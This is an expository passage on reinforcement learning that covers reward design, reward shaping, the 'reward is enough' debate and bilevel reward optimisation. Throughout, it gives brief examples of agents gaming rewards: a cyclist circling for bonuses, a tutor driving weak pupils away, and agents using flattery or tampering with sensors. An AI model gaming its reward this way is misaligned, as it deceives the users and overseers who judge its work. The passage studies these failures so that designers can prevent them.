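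Patel raised a stronger objection during the interview. Drawing on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, he argued that much of what people know is too complicated for one person to work out alone. Hunting seals in the Arctic involves finding breathing holes, making the right tools and many other steps, and someone who experimented from scratch would starve before learning how. People learn such skills from their elders, by watching and through language. Sutton accepted that this happens and that it may distinguish people from other animals, but described it as a small addition to more basic learning.

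The way a squirrel learns may explain how a person learns to balance or grasp, but it hardly explains how a person learns chemistry. Besides providing actions to copy, language passes on what other people have learned from experience. Someone who hears that the ice is thin near the river can avoid it without first falling in. In this sense, human text is partly a record of grounded outcomes, such as laboratory results, accident reports and accounts of failed repairs, and a model trained on it can learn some of what people learned by acting.

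A model trained on static human data inherits people's mistakes along with their knowledge, in the same form. A person who is told that the ice on a river is safe can go and test it, ask a question, or notice that the speaker has never been there. Ma and Narayanan (2026) similarly argue in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* that a system can predict language very well from text alone, but needs to act and receive feedback to learn what its own actions cause. They do not think this requires a physical body, since a program can act and receive feedback on the internet.

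The practical disagreement has since narrowed. Sutton's 2026 remarks on prior knowledge show that he objects less to starting from human text than to stopping there, and Patel and Karpathy don't want agents to stop there either. The remaining dispute is whether a network trained by imitation is a good foundation for an agent that keeps learning, or one that developers will later have to abandon. The comparisons in Go and StarCraft cannot settle this, since none of those programs started from a general model of human text.

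### Choosing a starting point

Imitation alone makes sense when the aim is to match competent people and mistakes are dangerous or expensive. For example, the developer of a machine that handles medicines may have years of good records but no acceptable way to let an agent experiment. Imitation also suits tasks with no dependable measure of success where resemblance is the goal, such as writing in a particular person's style. When imitation is used alone, the demonstrations should include recoveries from mistakes as well as smooth performances. If an expert has time to correct the agent, DAgger offers much of the benefit of interaction without requiring a reward.

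Training an agent first by imitation and then by interaction is the best-supported choice when a task takes many correct steps and a checker can recognise success. The human data need only make the agent succeed occasionally. A developer can test this before a long training run by letting the starting model attempt each task a few hundred times. If it succeeds in a few per cent of the attempts, reinforcement learning can learn from those successes. If it never succeeds, more demonstrations or easier tasks will probably help more than further trial and error. The risk is that the agent stays close to human habits, particularly if training penalises it for departing from them, as AlphaStar's training did.

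Starting without human data has the strongest record where the rules are exact, attempts take little time and compute, and even a beginner's attempts produce useful feedback. Self-play in Go meets all of these conditions. The agent always faces an opponent at its own level, and one side wins even when both play randomly, so the reward distinguishes better play from worse at every stage. A program that writes software at random gets almost no useful feedback, because practically every attempt fails. Starting without human data also avoids inheriting human errors and gives the clearest evidence of what an agent can learn from experience alone. But an agent that must work with people eventually needs their language and conventions, which it can only get from people.

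## Choosing a reward grounded in outcomes

Reinforcement learning can build on an agent's occasional successes only if there is a way to identify them. The rules of a game do this, but in most other work the developer has to choose the reward, and the agent learns to do whatever raises it. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) noted that Sutton and Barto's textbook gives this choice only four paragraphs. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and found basic flaws in most of the rewards.

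### From a goal to a number

To turn a goal into a reward, a developer can first state the goal as an outcome, list its measurable consequences, and check whether the agent can influence each one and how soon the effect shows. The developer can then combine the consequences into one number and test the resulting ranking before training.

For a self-driving car, the goal might be to bring passengers to their destination safely, legally and without wasting time or fuel. Keeping to the centre of the lane is a way to achieve that goal, so it does not belong in the goal itself. Knox and colleagues condense the advice of two standard textbooks into a rule: "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". At least 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed broke this rule. In one, the reward function penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving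 unpredictably.

When an agent drives a car, the measurable consequences include progress, journey time, collisions, broken traffic laws, fuel use, wear on the car, passenger comfort and effects on people outside the car, such as cyclists and residents. The reward gives the agent no reason to account for any consequence it leaves out. If the reward includes two measures of the same thing, such as journey time and average speed on a fixed route, that thing counts twice.

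Some grounded signals make poor rewards because the agent can hardly affect them. Silver and Sutton suggest measured carbon dioxide levels as a reward for a science agent working on global warming. No single experiment changes the world's carbon dioxide by a detectable amount, and any effect would take years to appear, so nearly all the variation in the agent's reward would come from other causes. The amount of carbon dioxide that a new material absorbs in a laboratory test is a more useful reward, although a material that does well in the laboratory may be too expensive to use.

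To combine the signals, the developer has to decide how much of one is worth how much of another, such as how many minutes of delay are as bad as one scraped bumper. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) raises the question of what a reward of 7 means. The number has no meaning apart from these exchange rates, because multiplying every reward by ten leaves every preference the same. Knox and colleagues propose money as the unit for driving, which would make the rates easier for outsiders to question.

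The last step is to compare the reward's ranking of outcomes with people's. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use an example in which a safe drive has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A policy that drives safely nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time has an expected return of

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4

An agent with this reward would therefore choose the risky drive, while most people would stay parked. The developer can measure how far the reward is from acceptable by finding the crash rate p at which driving and parking have the same expected reward. Solving 10(1 − p) = 50p gives p = 1/6, or one crash in six drives. If people would accept one crash in a million drives, the crash penalty has to be about 10 million.

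Muslimani and colleagues turn such comparisons into a score. A person ranks several outcomes, and the developer ranks the same outcomes by expected return. If there are no ties, the score is

(P − Q) / (P + Q)

where P is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree and Q the number on which they disagree. Full agreement gives 1 and a complete reversal gives −1. In the driving example there are four outcomes and so six pairs. Someone who prefers parking to the risky drive disagrees with the reward about one pair, and the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. That may look tolerable, but people's lives depend on the one pair in dispute, so a developer should look at the disagreements as well as the score.

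In a study with 11 practitioners, access to the score raised their rate of picking rewards that led to good policies by 41%. The study was small and used a toy world in which an agent looks for food and water. Still, ranking a few dozen outcomes takes much less time than training an agent and then finding out that the reward was wrong.

### Where the reward can come from

Six sources of reward are common, and they differ in accuracy, speed, cost and how easily agents can exploit them. The table gives general tendencies, but individual cases can differ a lot.

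| Source | Accuracy | Delay | Cost | Ease of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, such as a test suite or proof checker | Very high for what it checks, none for the rest | Seconds to hours | High to build, low to run | Low for proofs, higher for incomplete tests |
| Physical measurement | High if the instrument measures the right thing | Seconds to years | Equipment and experiments | Moderate, since an agent may affect the sensor instead |
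| Business metric, such as sales | An exact count of part of the goal | Days to months | Low, since firms already collect it | High, for example through pressure selling |
| Users' reports | Good for how people feel, weaker for long-term effects | Minutes to months | Users' time | High, for example through flattery |
| Learned judge | Limited by the ratings it learned from | Seconds | Low per answer | High, especially with unfamiliar answers |
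| Written rubric | Depends on the criteria and the grader | Seconds if a model grades | Experts' time to write it | Moderate to high |

Even an exact verifier checks only what people specify. AlphaProof's proof checker, for example, could not detect a mistranslated problem. Similarly, a repaired program can pass every test and still fail in a feature that no test covers.

A rubric is a list of criteria, each worth some points, that a person or a language model uses to grade an answer. How much human prejudgement it reintroduces depends on the evidence the grader has. Suppose a rubric for the repair agent gives five points if the tests pass, two if the change leaves unrelated files alone, and three if a colleague would find the explanation clear. The grader can award the first five points by running the tests. It can also check which files changed, although somebody decided in advance that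 leaving unrelated files alone was worth two points. For the last three points, the grader has to predict a colleague's reaction, because no colleague reads the explanation. The developer could ground these points by having a colleague read it and then try to extend the repair.

A learned judge, such as a language model, also prejudges a lesson plan when it scores the plan by reading it, because its standards come from human text and ratings. It can do this millions of times without a person present, so any mistake in those standards affects every lesson. If the model instead reads the pupil's answers a month after the lesson, it is grading an outcome, much as an examiner does. It may still grade badly, but people can check its grades against other evidence of what the pupil knows.

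Developers have also tried letting a language model choose the reward. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) describes LEARN-Opt, a system that starts from a plain description of a machine and its task. A language model writes several candidate rewards, the system trains an agent on each, and the model then writes metrics for comparing the agents. The system applies these metrics to recordings of what the agents did, so it compares them by the consequences of their actions in simulation. But the metrics still rest on prejudgement, because the model decides what counts as good performance from the description alone.

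LEARN-Opt matched or outperformed Eureka, an earlier system that needs a person to supply the metric. However, the average candidate reward failed, and Cardenoso and Caarls had to run the process several times to find good ones. A sensible-looking reward written by a language model therefore needs testing like any other.

### A Spanish tutor with three possible rewards

Silver and Sutton suggest exam results as the reward for an agent that helps someone learn Spanish. A developer could also use a teacher's rating of each lesson plan, or ask pupils after each lesson how satisfied they are. Suppose the tutor could follow one of three teaching policies, with these invented scores:

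| Teaching policy | Teacher's rating (out of 10) | Pupil's satisfaction (out of 10) | Exam after six months (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook: explains each rule in order, then sets exercises | **9** | 5 | 62 |
| Conversation: chats about the pupil's interests and rarely corrects | 6 | **9** | 55 |
| Recall: asks about old mistakes and waits for an answer before helping | 5 | 4 | **78** |

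A tutoring agent rewarded for high ratings from the teacher learns the textbook policy. If the reward is pupils' satisfaction, it learns to chat with them, and if the reward is their exam scores, it learns to make them recall the material.

The teacher's rating is a prejudgement. Satisfaction is a grounded reward, but it measures enjoyment, and the goal was to learn Spanish. In this example, the grounded reward leads to a worse exam result than the prejudgement does.

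The exam has problems too. A written exam can undervalue the conversation policy, which may be the best of the three for a pupil who wants to talk to relatives in Seville, so the exam should include a spoken part. Some pupils also start out knowing more than others, which the developer can correct for by rewarding improvement since an entry test. If pupils who quit before the exam are left out of the average, the tutor can raise its reward by driving weak pupils away, so the developer should count pupils who quit as having failed.

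Chance differences between pupils also make small gaps between policies hard to detect. Suppose scores on the same policy have a standard deviation of 15 points for reasons unrelated to the tutor. About 14 pupils per policy would then give a good chance of detecting the 16-point gap between recall and textbook, but a 3-point gap would require about 400 per policy. Every result would also take six months to arrive. The satisfaction score measures the wrong thing, but it is tempting to use because it is available after every lesson.

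### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

Developers often deal with slow or rare rewards by adding smaller ones for progress. This practice, called reward shaping, can go badly wrong. In a 1998 experiment, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting the bonus on each lap (recounted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

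Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The developer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which works like height on a map. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an additional reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains reward when it climbs and pays it back when it descends. Over a whole attempt that ends after T steps, the additional rewards add up to

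Σₜ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because every term in between cancels. If the potential of the final situation is 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This amount depends on where the agent started and not on anything it did, so it shifts the return of every policy equally and the best policy stays the best.

In a simple example, the repair agent has two possible states before the episode ends: the faulty file is closed or open. When the file is closed, the agent can open it. When it is open, the agent can close it again or repair the program, which earns 1 and ends the episode. Let γ be 0.9, and let the potential be 0 when the file is closed, 0.5 when it is open and 0 at the end. Opening the file then earns an additional 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and closing it reduces the reward by 0.5. Closing happens one step later, so this reduction is discounted to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and opening and then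 closing the file earns nothing overall.

If the developer breaks the rule by giving a bonus of 0.5 for each opening and no penalty for closing, the returns are as follows.

| Behaviour | No shaping | Potential-based shaping | Simple bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the file and repair the program | **0.90** | **0.90** | 1.40 |
| Open, close, open again, then repair | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.63 |
| Open and close forever | 0 | 0 | **2.63** |

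With the simple bonus, the best policy never repairs anything. A bonus below about 0.21 would have been harmless here, but the developer would have to know the environment well to calculate that limit. Ng and colleagues proved that, without such knowledge, any added reward that doesn't have the potential form may make a worse policy optimal.

A good potential is an estimate of the reward still to come. For the Spanish tutor, it could be the exam score predicted by a short weekly test. The tutor would gain reward when the prediction rose and lose reward when it fell. At the end, the potential would drop to 0, so only the exam score would count. If the developer let the tutor keep its points from the weekly tests, the tutor would be trained partly to raise scores on those tests.

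The theorem does not guarantee faster learning, and a misleading potential can send an agent in the wrong direction for a long time. Shaping also cannot fix a reward that was wrong to begin with. Knox and colleagues warn that other forms of shaping may speed up learning while lowering the best performance the agent can reach, so the developer sees only the faster learning.

### The "reward is enough" debate

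Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Reward is enough* that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward, a hypothesis the 2025 essay repeats. A squirrel that acts to reduce its hunger needs to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead thieves. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would need perception, memory and enough language to predict the next mess. On this view, a developer does not need a separate objective for each ability.

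The best evidence in "Reward is Enough" is AlphaZero, which was rewarded only for winning and learned openings, tactics and endgames in the process. The paper acknowledges that Go is a simple environment and presents the extension to general intelligence as a conjecture.

TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objected that the hypothesis is so vague that it is almost meaningless, and that its supporters repeat it instead of offering specific evidence. The objection has some merit, since an observer can nearly always invent a reward that explains an animal's behaviour afterwards. Silver and colleagues anticipated this. They agree that a suitably chosen reward can produce almost any behaviour, but they make the stronger claim that the abilities should appear even when the reward does not specify them. Researchers could test that by training an agent on one simple reward and looking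 for skills that the reward does not specify.

Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, argued more broadly that reward maximisation does not explain knowledge, language or social intelligence. He traced the belief that it does to behaviourism and to economists' view of people as calculating maximisers.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept reward maximisation but reject reducing reward to a single number. Animals have separate drives for hunger, thirst, pain and company, which work on different timescales. Pain needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours. They argue that an agent should likewise receive several rewards and keep them separate. It can then adjust quickly if its user's priorities change, because it has been learning about every reward, whereas an agent that has observed only the total has to start learning again.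 They also consider it too dangerous to build a very capable agent that maximises one number, because nothing protects what the number omits.

*Reward is enough* gives a developer less help with choosing a reward than its title suggests, because Silver and colleagues expect many different rewards to produce similar abilities. If they are right, the choice of reward affects what an agent does with its abilities more than how capable it becomes. For example, a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness could use its language skills to persuade children to make less mess, or to persuade the family to eat elsewhere.

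### Goals that no single reward can express

Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that every goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Researchers have tested this mathematically, mostly for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current situation, the action and the next situation.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that no Markov reward can express some goals. For example, a robot that patrols two corridors in turn might have to go clockwise in one and anticlockwise in the other, in either order. If a Markov reward made both acceptable patrols optimal, clockwise and anticlockwise would be equally good in each corridor. Going clockwise in both would then be optimal too, although the goal forbids it. Another such goal is to always move in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

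Abel and colleagues also found an efficient method that constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It requires a complete description of a small environment, so it would not work for an agent on the open internet. More important in practice, they showed that a goal can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, so a reward that is right in a simulator can be wrong outside it.

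Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals a Markov reward can express, if the discount may vary from step to step. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories and prove that a reward exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

- The person can compare any two prospects, even if only to be indifferent between them.
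- The preferences contain no cycles.
- Adding the same chance of some third outcome to both options does not reverse a preference.
- For any good, middling and bad outcome, some gamble between the good and the bad is exactly as attractive as the middling one.
- An earlier step can shrink the strength of a preference between two futures by a fixed factor, but cannot otherwise change it.

The patrol goal breaks the last condition because the right direction in the second corridor depends on the direction the robot took in the first. Letting the robot remember its first direction and making the reward depend on that memory solves the problem. Many of the counterexamples have this solution, so they are as much about what a reward can take into account as about whether one number is enough.

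Goals that balance several outcomes are harder. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of policies by several average returns only if the ranking amounts to a weighted sum. The Spanish tutor shows what this excludes. Add a mixed policy that scores 66 in the exam and 6 for satisfaction, which many parents might prefer. If each point of satisfaction is worth w exam points, the totals are:

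- conversation: 55 + 9w
- mixed: 66 + 6w
- recall: 78 + 4w

The mixed policy beats conversation only if w is below about 3.7, and beats recall only if w is above 6. No value of w meets both conditions, so the agent never settles on the mixed policy, however the developer sets the weights.

The developer can get the mixed policy by giving one reward at the end of each course, equal to the exam score if the pupil's satisfaction was at least 6 and to 0 otherwise. The reward is still a single number, but the developer computes it by applying a rule to each pupil instead of adding up averages. Requiring an average satisfaction of 6 would not work, because the tutor could reach exactly that average by chatting with 40% of its pupils and drilling the other 60%. This would give an exam score of 68.8 but leave most of the pupils unhappy.

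Skalse and Abate found similar limits for caution. Many people prefer a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. In general, no Markov reward can build this caution into an agent's total return. They also studied goals about what an agent could do, such as always being able to return to its starting point. A software agent with such a goal would keep the means to undo its changes even if it never needed them. An ordinary reward usually cannot express this kind of goal because it depends on what happened, not on what was possible.

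Silver and colleagues wrote that a single reward can represent caution. Their definition lets the reward depend on the agent's whole history, while Skalse and Abate's does not, so they disagree less than it appears. Other researchers change how the agent combines its rewards. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) generalises the standard learning equations from the discounted sum to any summary of the rewards that a program can update step by step with a fixed amount of memory. An agent could then maximise its worst reward, for example, but not its median reward.

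*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that living things mostly have limits to respect, such as a range of safe temperatures, rather than quantities to maximise. This is also a useful way to think about agents. When a goal includes something that must never happen, a developer should usually make it a hard limit on the agent's actions, because if it is only a penalty in a weighted sum, large enough gains on other terms can outweigh it.

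### Outcomes that nobody can check

All of this depends on being able to measure the outcome, but much valuable work has outcomes that no program can measure. Even experts often disagree about whether an essay is insightful, a manager's decision is wise or a conversation is comforting.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving rules. Much of its success depended on its user, who interpreted the results and threw out unproductive rules by hand. Ren and colleagues think today's self-improving agents still lack reliable ways to evaluate themselves.

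Silver and colleagues answered this objection in 2021 by arguing that people can supply the missing signal. Clicks, surveys and spoken comments can all serve as rewards, even for goals that people recognise only when they see them. This greatly extends what an agent can learn from, because a person can say a week later whether a conversation helped, without a verifier. But people can report only what they notice. A patient may feel grateful for a drug that will damage their liver in ten years, and nobody can observe the accident that a good safety inspection prevented.

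*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses people's corrections instead of their opinions to train a tool that suggests code to programmers at Tencent Cloud. A programmer may accept a suggestion, edit it or write something else. Once the programmer has moved on, Echo takes the code left in that place as the right answer and has a language model trim it to a suitable length. It then trains the tool to produce that code from the original context. The share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, and the improvement carried over to users outside the company.

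Echo gets useful training data from ordinary work without asking anyone for ratings. But it still trains by imitation, because the target is code that a person wrote or approved. The tool therefore mainly learns what its users already know. Its measure of success, whether programmers accept a suggestion, is also close to a prejudgement, since they often accept code after reading it but before running it. A better grounded measure would be how much of the accepted code was still in the program and working a few months later.

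Most jobs mix work that a developer can check with work that nobody can. A client report, for example, contains figures that a program can verify and advice whose value may never be clear. An agent rewarded only for the figures has no reason to improve the advice, and may neglect it if the two compete for time. The developer can score the advice with a rubric or a learned judge and accept the limits of human prejudgement, ideally following up with some clients later to see whether the highly scored advice worked out. The developer can also use any outcomes that arrive while the agent is still learning to correct the reward. If no outcomes are available to compare with the score, imitating good advisers is safer than maximising it.

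## Letting user feedback adjust the reward

A developer who finds that a reward produces the wrong behaviour can change the reward and train the agent again. Silver and Sutton propose automating this correction with user feedback. In their sketch, a neural network computes the reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. If a user asks for help getting fitter, the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and daily steps. The user occasionally reports how satisfied they are, and these reports change how the network combines the signals.

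This is two-level optimisation. An outer process adjusts the reward, and an inner process trains the agent on it:

choose φ to maximise U(π_φ), where π_φ is the policy that maximises E[Σₜ γᵗ r_φ(hₜ, aₜ)]

Here φ (phi) stands for the adjustable numbers in the reward, such as the weights on steps and sleep, and r_φ is the reward they define. As before, hₜ is everything the agent has observed by step t and aₜ is its action. The inner process finds π_φ, the policy that earns the most of this reward on average. U(π_φ) is the average feedback from users when the agent follows that policy.

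People give feedback rarely, while a fitness tracker records data all day, so using users' satisfaction directly as the reward would give the agent less to learn from. With two levels, the agent learns from the tracker, and the feedback only has to set the weights in the reward. Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of human data can support a large amount of autonomous learning in this way. Human judgement still decides which reward is used, but users can judge the results after living with them instead of prejudging them.

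### A fitness assistant with two plans

Suppose the assistant can choose between plan A, long walks late in the evening, and plan B, shorter walks before dinner. Each plan has one score for its effect on the user's step count and another for its effect on their sleep.

| Plan | Steps | Sleep | Reward with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Reward with weights 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.0 | −0.8 | **0.82** | −0.08 |
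| B | +0.5 | +0.3 | 0.48 | **0.38** |

The developer starts with a weight of 0.9 on steps and 0.1 on sleep, so the agent learns plan A. Two weeks later the user is exhausted and rates the assistant 3 out of 10. The outer process tries other weights and arrives at 0.4 on steps and 0.6 on sleep. The agent now learns plan B, and the user's rating rises to 7.

Finding the new weights is hard because a change in the weights can leave the agent's plan the same. If the weight on steps is w and the weight on sleep is 1 − w, plan A earns 1.8w − 0.8 and plan B earns 0.2w + 0.3. The two are equal when w is about 0.69. The agent therefore still chooses plan A when w drops from 0.9 to 0.7, so the user notices no difference and the ratings don't show that the outer process is moving in the right direction. The problem is milder if the agent chooses its plan partly at random, because each small reduction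 in w then makes plan B a little more likely.

The reason for a rating of 3 is also unclear from the rating alone. The user might be unhappy about their sleep, the weather or a badly worded message, and the outer process can only identify the cause by comparing ratings under different weights.

### The optimal reward problem

The idea of searching for a reward comes from research on animal motivation. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, started from the observation that evolution selects animals for reproductive success, while each animal learns during its life from hunger, pain and curiosity. They treated evolution as the outer process and the animal's learning as the inner one. For a given agent, the optimal reward is

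r* = the reward r that maximises E[F(h)]

where h is the history of the agent's whole life as it learns from r, F(h) is the fitness of that history, and the average covers all the environments in which the agent might live. Since F counts the whole life, mistakes made while learning lower the score. U(π_φ) leaves them out, because it measures only the finished policy. For a fitness assistant the difference matters, since the user lives through the bad plans too.

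In one experiment by Singh, Lewis and Barto, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness went up by one for every step it was not hungry. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. Of the 3,240 rewards they tried, every one that beat the best reward based only on hunger also penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a great deal. Some rewards weighted drinking so heavily that the agent neglected to eat.

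The best reward for an agent can therefore differ from its designer's goal. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, proposed that the difference compensates for the agent's limitations. They tested this with a simulated bird on a grid of three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird cannot see a worm until it reaches the same square. It plans with a learned model of its environment, but the model uses only the bird's current observation, so the bird cannot take into account which corridors it has just checked.

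| Agent | Worms per step | Steps per worm |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's reward: 1 for each worm | 0.0000086 | about 116,000 |
| Random movement | 0.0060 | 167 |
| Best internal reward | 0.0745 | 13 |
| Agent that remembers which corridors it has checked | 0.1153 | 9 |

In runs of 200,000 steps, the bird with the designer's reward ate fewer than two worms on average. Singh, Lewis and colleagues explain in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that it got stuck because, once it has eaten at the end of a corridor, its model predicts that there may be food there again. Each fruitless visit lowers the predicted chance, but never to zero, because the model calculates it from how often the bird has found food there. So the bird keeps going back to that corridor, even though the next worm is always in a different one. Random movement works about 700 times better because it eventually takes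 the bird elsewhere.

The best internal reward was

0.147 × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. An action it took one step ago earns no bonus, while one it took ten steps ago earns about 0.9 of the full bonus. The bird therefore does best by working through the corridors in turn. Its model still predicts food in the wrong places, but the bonus outweighs these predictions. It found worms at about 65% of the rate of the bird with a memory, which could not see distant worms either.

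As Singh and colleagues point out, potential-based shaping could not have fixed this. It leaves the best policy unchanged, and the policy that looked best to the bird was the problem.

How much an internal reward helps depends on the agent. In another version of the task, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. An internal reward made no difference when the bird could not plan at all, or when it could plan at least eight steps ahead, which was enough to reach any worm. Between those limits, the reward helped a lot, sometimes as much as planning two steps further. A developer who replaces an agent with a more capable one should therefore expect to adjust the reward again. Changing the environment may matter less. Sorg and colleagues optimised a reward for a grid with a dark room, then tested it on a grid with a strong wind. The agent averaged 0.0782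 worms per step there, nearly as many as with the reward optimised for the windy grid (0.0806) and far more than with the designer's reward (0.0335).

### Methods for finding a better reward

The simplest method is to train a separate agent on each candidate reward and keep the reward that produces the best results. Singh and colleagues did this in their early experiments, one of which compared 54,000 rewards. The method works with any kind of agent and any measure of success, but it needs a full training run for every candidate. If each of the 3,240 rewards in the hunger experiment took a month to test with one user, the search would take 270 years. A developer with many users could run trials in parallel, but most of those users would get a bad assistant.

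Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, avoid the separate training runs by calculating how a small change in the reward would affect the agent's next update. Their agent plays a game and trains on the score plus a learned bonus, whose only purpose is to raise the score. Each round has three steps:

1. The agent plays, and an ordinary update based on the score and the bonus changes its weights from θ to θ′.
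2. The algorithm estimates how a small change in θ′ would affect the score alone.
3. It calculates how a small change in the bonus would have affected θ′, multiplies this by the result of step 2, and adjusts the bonus in the direction that raises the score.

With user feedback in place of the score, this is the chain rule:

dU/dφ = dU/dθ′ × dθ′/dφ

The fitness assistant's reward has only one adjustable number, the weight w on steps. Suppose w is 0.9, the agent chooses each plan half the time, and θ is the log-odds of choosing plan B. Plan B earns 0.34 less than plan A, so with a step size of 1, an average update lowers θ from 0 to θ′ = −0.085. The derivative of θ′ with respect to w is −0.4, so a higher weight on steps would have lowered it further. Users rate plan A 3 and plan B 7, so the derivative of satisfaction with respect to θ′ is about 1. Multiplying the two derivatives gives about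 −0.4, which means that lowering w should raise satisfaction. With an outer step size of 0.25, the algorithm lowers w from 0.9 to 0.8 after a single agent update, before the agent has finished learning to choose plan A.

Zheng and colleagues tested the method on 15 Atari games and several simulated robots, and it improved performance on most but not all of them. In the Atari games, they tried 24 combinations of settings for their method and reported the best, but left the ordinary agent on its standard settings, so the comparison somewhat favours the learned bonus. The calculation also covers only the next update, so it can miss a reward whose benefits appear after a long period of learning.

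Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, look at the end of training instead. They assume that the inner process settles at a fixed point, where further updates leave the policy unchanged. If g(θ, φ) is the average update, then g = 0 at that point. Implicit differentiation of this equation gives

dθ/dφ = −(∂g/∂θ)⁻¹ × ∂g/∂φ

which is how far the finished policy would move if the reward changed slightly. Suppose the fitness agent always keeps some randomness, and its training settles when the log-odds of plan B are five times plan B's advantage in reward. With w = 0.9, it chooses plan B 15% of the time. The formula gives dθ/dw = −8, so lowering w to 0.8 adds 0.8 to the log-odds and raises the share to 29%. The developer can predict this without training the agent again. In a large network, however, ∂g/∂θ has a row and a column for every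 weight, so its inverse has to be approximated. An agent that never stops learning may not reach a fixed point at all.

In one version of Gupta and colleagues' method, the reward is a weighted sum of a primary reward that measures success, a hint from the designer about how to succeed, and a learned term. If the hint misleads the agent, the outer process can set its weight to zero. The method also favors rewards that work with a low discount factor, because these let the agent learn early whether an action was good. Gupta and colleagues prefer this approach to potential-based shaping partly because they proved that shaping leaves the average policy-gradient update unchanged and can make individual updates noisier. Their method can correct for a bad hint but not a bad primary reward, since the outer process uses the primary reward to judge everything else.

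A language model can also write the candidate rewards as programs, as in LEARN-Opt. Programs can express rules that a weighted sum cannot, such as giving no credit for steps after 9 p.m. A developer could then compare the candidates by users' ratings instead of the model's own metrics.

*RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (Singh, Sredharan and colleagues, 2026) describes Bi-NAC, a method that adjusts the advice an agent receives rather than its reward. It trains two language models together, an actor and a critic. The actor attempts a problem, the critic comments on the attempt, and the actor tries again. A verifier gives 1 if the second answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Training makes the critic's comments more probable when a correct answer follows them. The critic therefore learns to write comments that help this particular actor, since even a correct comment may not help it. The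 critic is the outer level of the optimization, because its objective accounts for how the actor learns to use the comments.

Bi-NAC addresses batches in which every attempt fails. When its developers trained a small model on programming tasks with ordinary reinforcement learning, 74% of the batches gave it nothing to learn from. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, a small model scored 26.2% before training and 36.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Comments from a fixed critic raised this to 39.6%, and Bi-NAC reached 46.6%. Bi-NAC uses two models with 2 billion weights in total, but size does not explain the result, since a single model with 3 billion weights scored only 41.4% after ordinary training. Bi-NAC's second attempt may account for part of the gain.

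None of these experiments used feedback from real users as the outer goal. Zheng and colleagues used scores from games and simulators, Gupta and colleagues used the designer's primary reward, and Bi-NAC used a verifier. These measures are exact and available after every attempt, while users' ratings are rare, vary for unrelated reasons and depend on what the users can see. The experiments show that two-level optimisation can work when the outer goal is reliable, but the reliability of user feedback is the part of Silver and Sutton's proposal most open to doubt.

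### DiscoRL: learning how to learn

Silver also worked on DiscoRL, a Google DeepMind project with a similar two-level structure but a different purpose. Reinforcement learning normally uses an update rule that people wrote, such as the formula given earlier for learning from outcomes. DiscoRL replaces the human-written rule with a neural network called a meta-network (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025). At the inner level, many agents learn in different environments, all using the same meta-network to update themselves. At the outer level, the algorithm measures how well the agents perform and adjusts the meta-network so that future agents learn better. The meta-network starts with random weights, so the first agents learn almost nothing useful.

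The team trained one version of DiscoRL, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and then used it unchanged to train agents in two other collections of environments, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They trained a second version, Disco103, on all three collections and tested both versions on three more games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. DiscoRL beat or roughly matched the best existing methods on several difficult benchmarks, and it improved as the team added more varied environments.

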